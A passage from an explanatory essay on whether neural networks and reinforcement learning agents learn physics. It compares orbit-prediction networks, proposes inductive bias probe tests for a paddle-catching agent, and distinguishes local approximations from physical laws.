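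| Context length | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long context, the network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. With only two positions, it can't do this. The next position is then approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

where Δt is the time between positions. This is the same relation that gives gravity from three heights of a falling ball. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

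The networks with longer contexts also predicted the orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing between these networks by prediction error would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

This is good evidence that a network's design influences what it represents, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues used ordinary linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe, so their results show that the force can be read from the network, but not that the network would use it in a new task. Because the star's pull is the same in all their data, the force depends only on the planet's current position. An untrained network might therefore also score fairly well, which is a risk with any probe.

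The fixed star also matters because two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly the star pulls it. The network with the short context must therefore have learned the strength of the pull as a constant. If the star were twice as heavy, the network's input would not show the difference, and it would predict the wrong path. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which has learned the mechanism could handle situations far outside its training data, but their own force-based network would fail with the heavier star.

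### An equivalent test for an agent

The inductive bias probe could be adapted to a reinforcement learning agent, such as a paddle agent trained with varied speeds, ledge heights and gravity. If the agent has learned the physics of the fall, it should learn related quantities quickly.

1. **Choose new targets.** The fall time, √(2h/g), is a good one because it depends on the same physics but was never what the agent had to output. Another is the ball's speed when it lands.
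2. **Fine-tune copies of the network** on perhaps 100 balls per target, and test them on new balls from the same range and then from outside it.
3. **Compare with other networks.** One should be untrained. Another should have trained on the same images with a reward that has nothing to do with the landing point, to show what the original reward contributed. A third model should receive the true speed, height and gravity, to show how well anything could do with 100 examples.
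4. **Separate the balls that need the same action.** With gravity at 10 m/s², a ball at 3 m/s from a 5 m ledge and a ball at 1.5 m/s from a 20 m ledge both land at 3 m. Catching them requires the same move, so the reward gives the agent no reason to keep them apart, even though one falls for 1 second and the other for 2. An agent that confuses only such pairs has learned what its reward required, like the Othello networks that confused boards with the same legal moves.

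An agent that has learned the law of the fall could still score low in the last step, because it might calculate the landing point correctly and then discard the height and speed. Ordinary probes of its earlier layers could show this.

Researchers could also change the reward instead of adding labels. For instance, they could reward the agent for placing the paddle under the point where the ball is halfway down. If the agent has a model of the fall, it should learn this in far fewer episodes than an untrained agent. A similar test would suit Peng and Zhu's mechanics agents, with a new target such as the sliding object's speed at the end of the curve.

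Richens et al. and Yamin et al. tested parts of this on actual agents. Both groups recovered transitions in small artificial environments, but neither measured how quickly an agent learns a new physical quantity.

### When a model deserves to be called physics

A model that works only over a limited range can still be physics, and it would be unreasonable to hold an agent to a stricter standard than a textbook. The textbook formula v√(2h/g), for example, ignores air resistance and would be badly wrong for a feather.

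Two differences matter more, and the first is how the errors behave outside the training range. The approximation v(1.5 − 0.05g) is within 2 cm of the correct landing point for every ball up to 4 m/s when gravity is between 9 and 11 m/s², but it fails when gravity is much weaker. The textbook formula stays correct at any strength of gravity as long as its other assumptions hold, and we can tell from those assumptions in advance when it will fail.

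The other difference is that the physical law helps with new questions. Speed, height and gravity also determine how long the ball falls and how hard it lands, while the approximation gives only a landing point, for one height of ledge. Similarly, Kepler's ellipses describe orbits very accurately but can't be used to work out the path of a ball falling from a ledge. The network that predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999 likewise could not predict forces from what it had learned.

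A local approximation may be good enough to justify using a robot that will never leave the range where it was tested, but it doesn't justify saying that the robot has learned physics. People will take that to mean the robot can handle conditions nobody has tested. Its makers can avoid the misunderstanding by stating the range and the error, such as "between 9 and 11 m/s², from a 5 m ledge, the agent moves to within 2 cm of the landing point".
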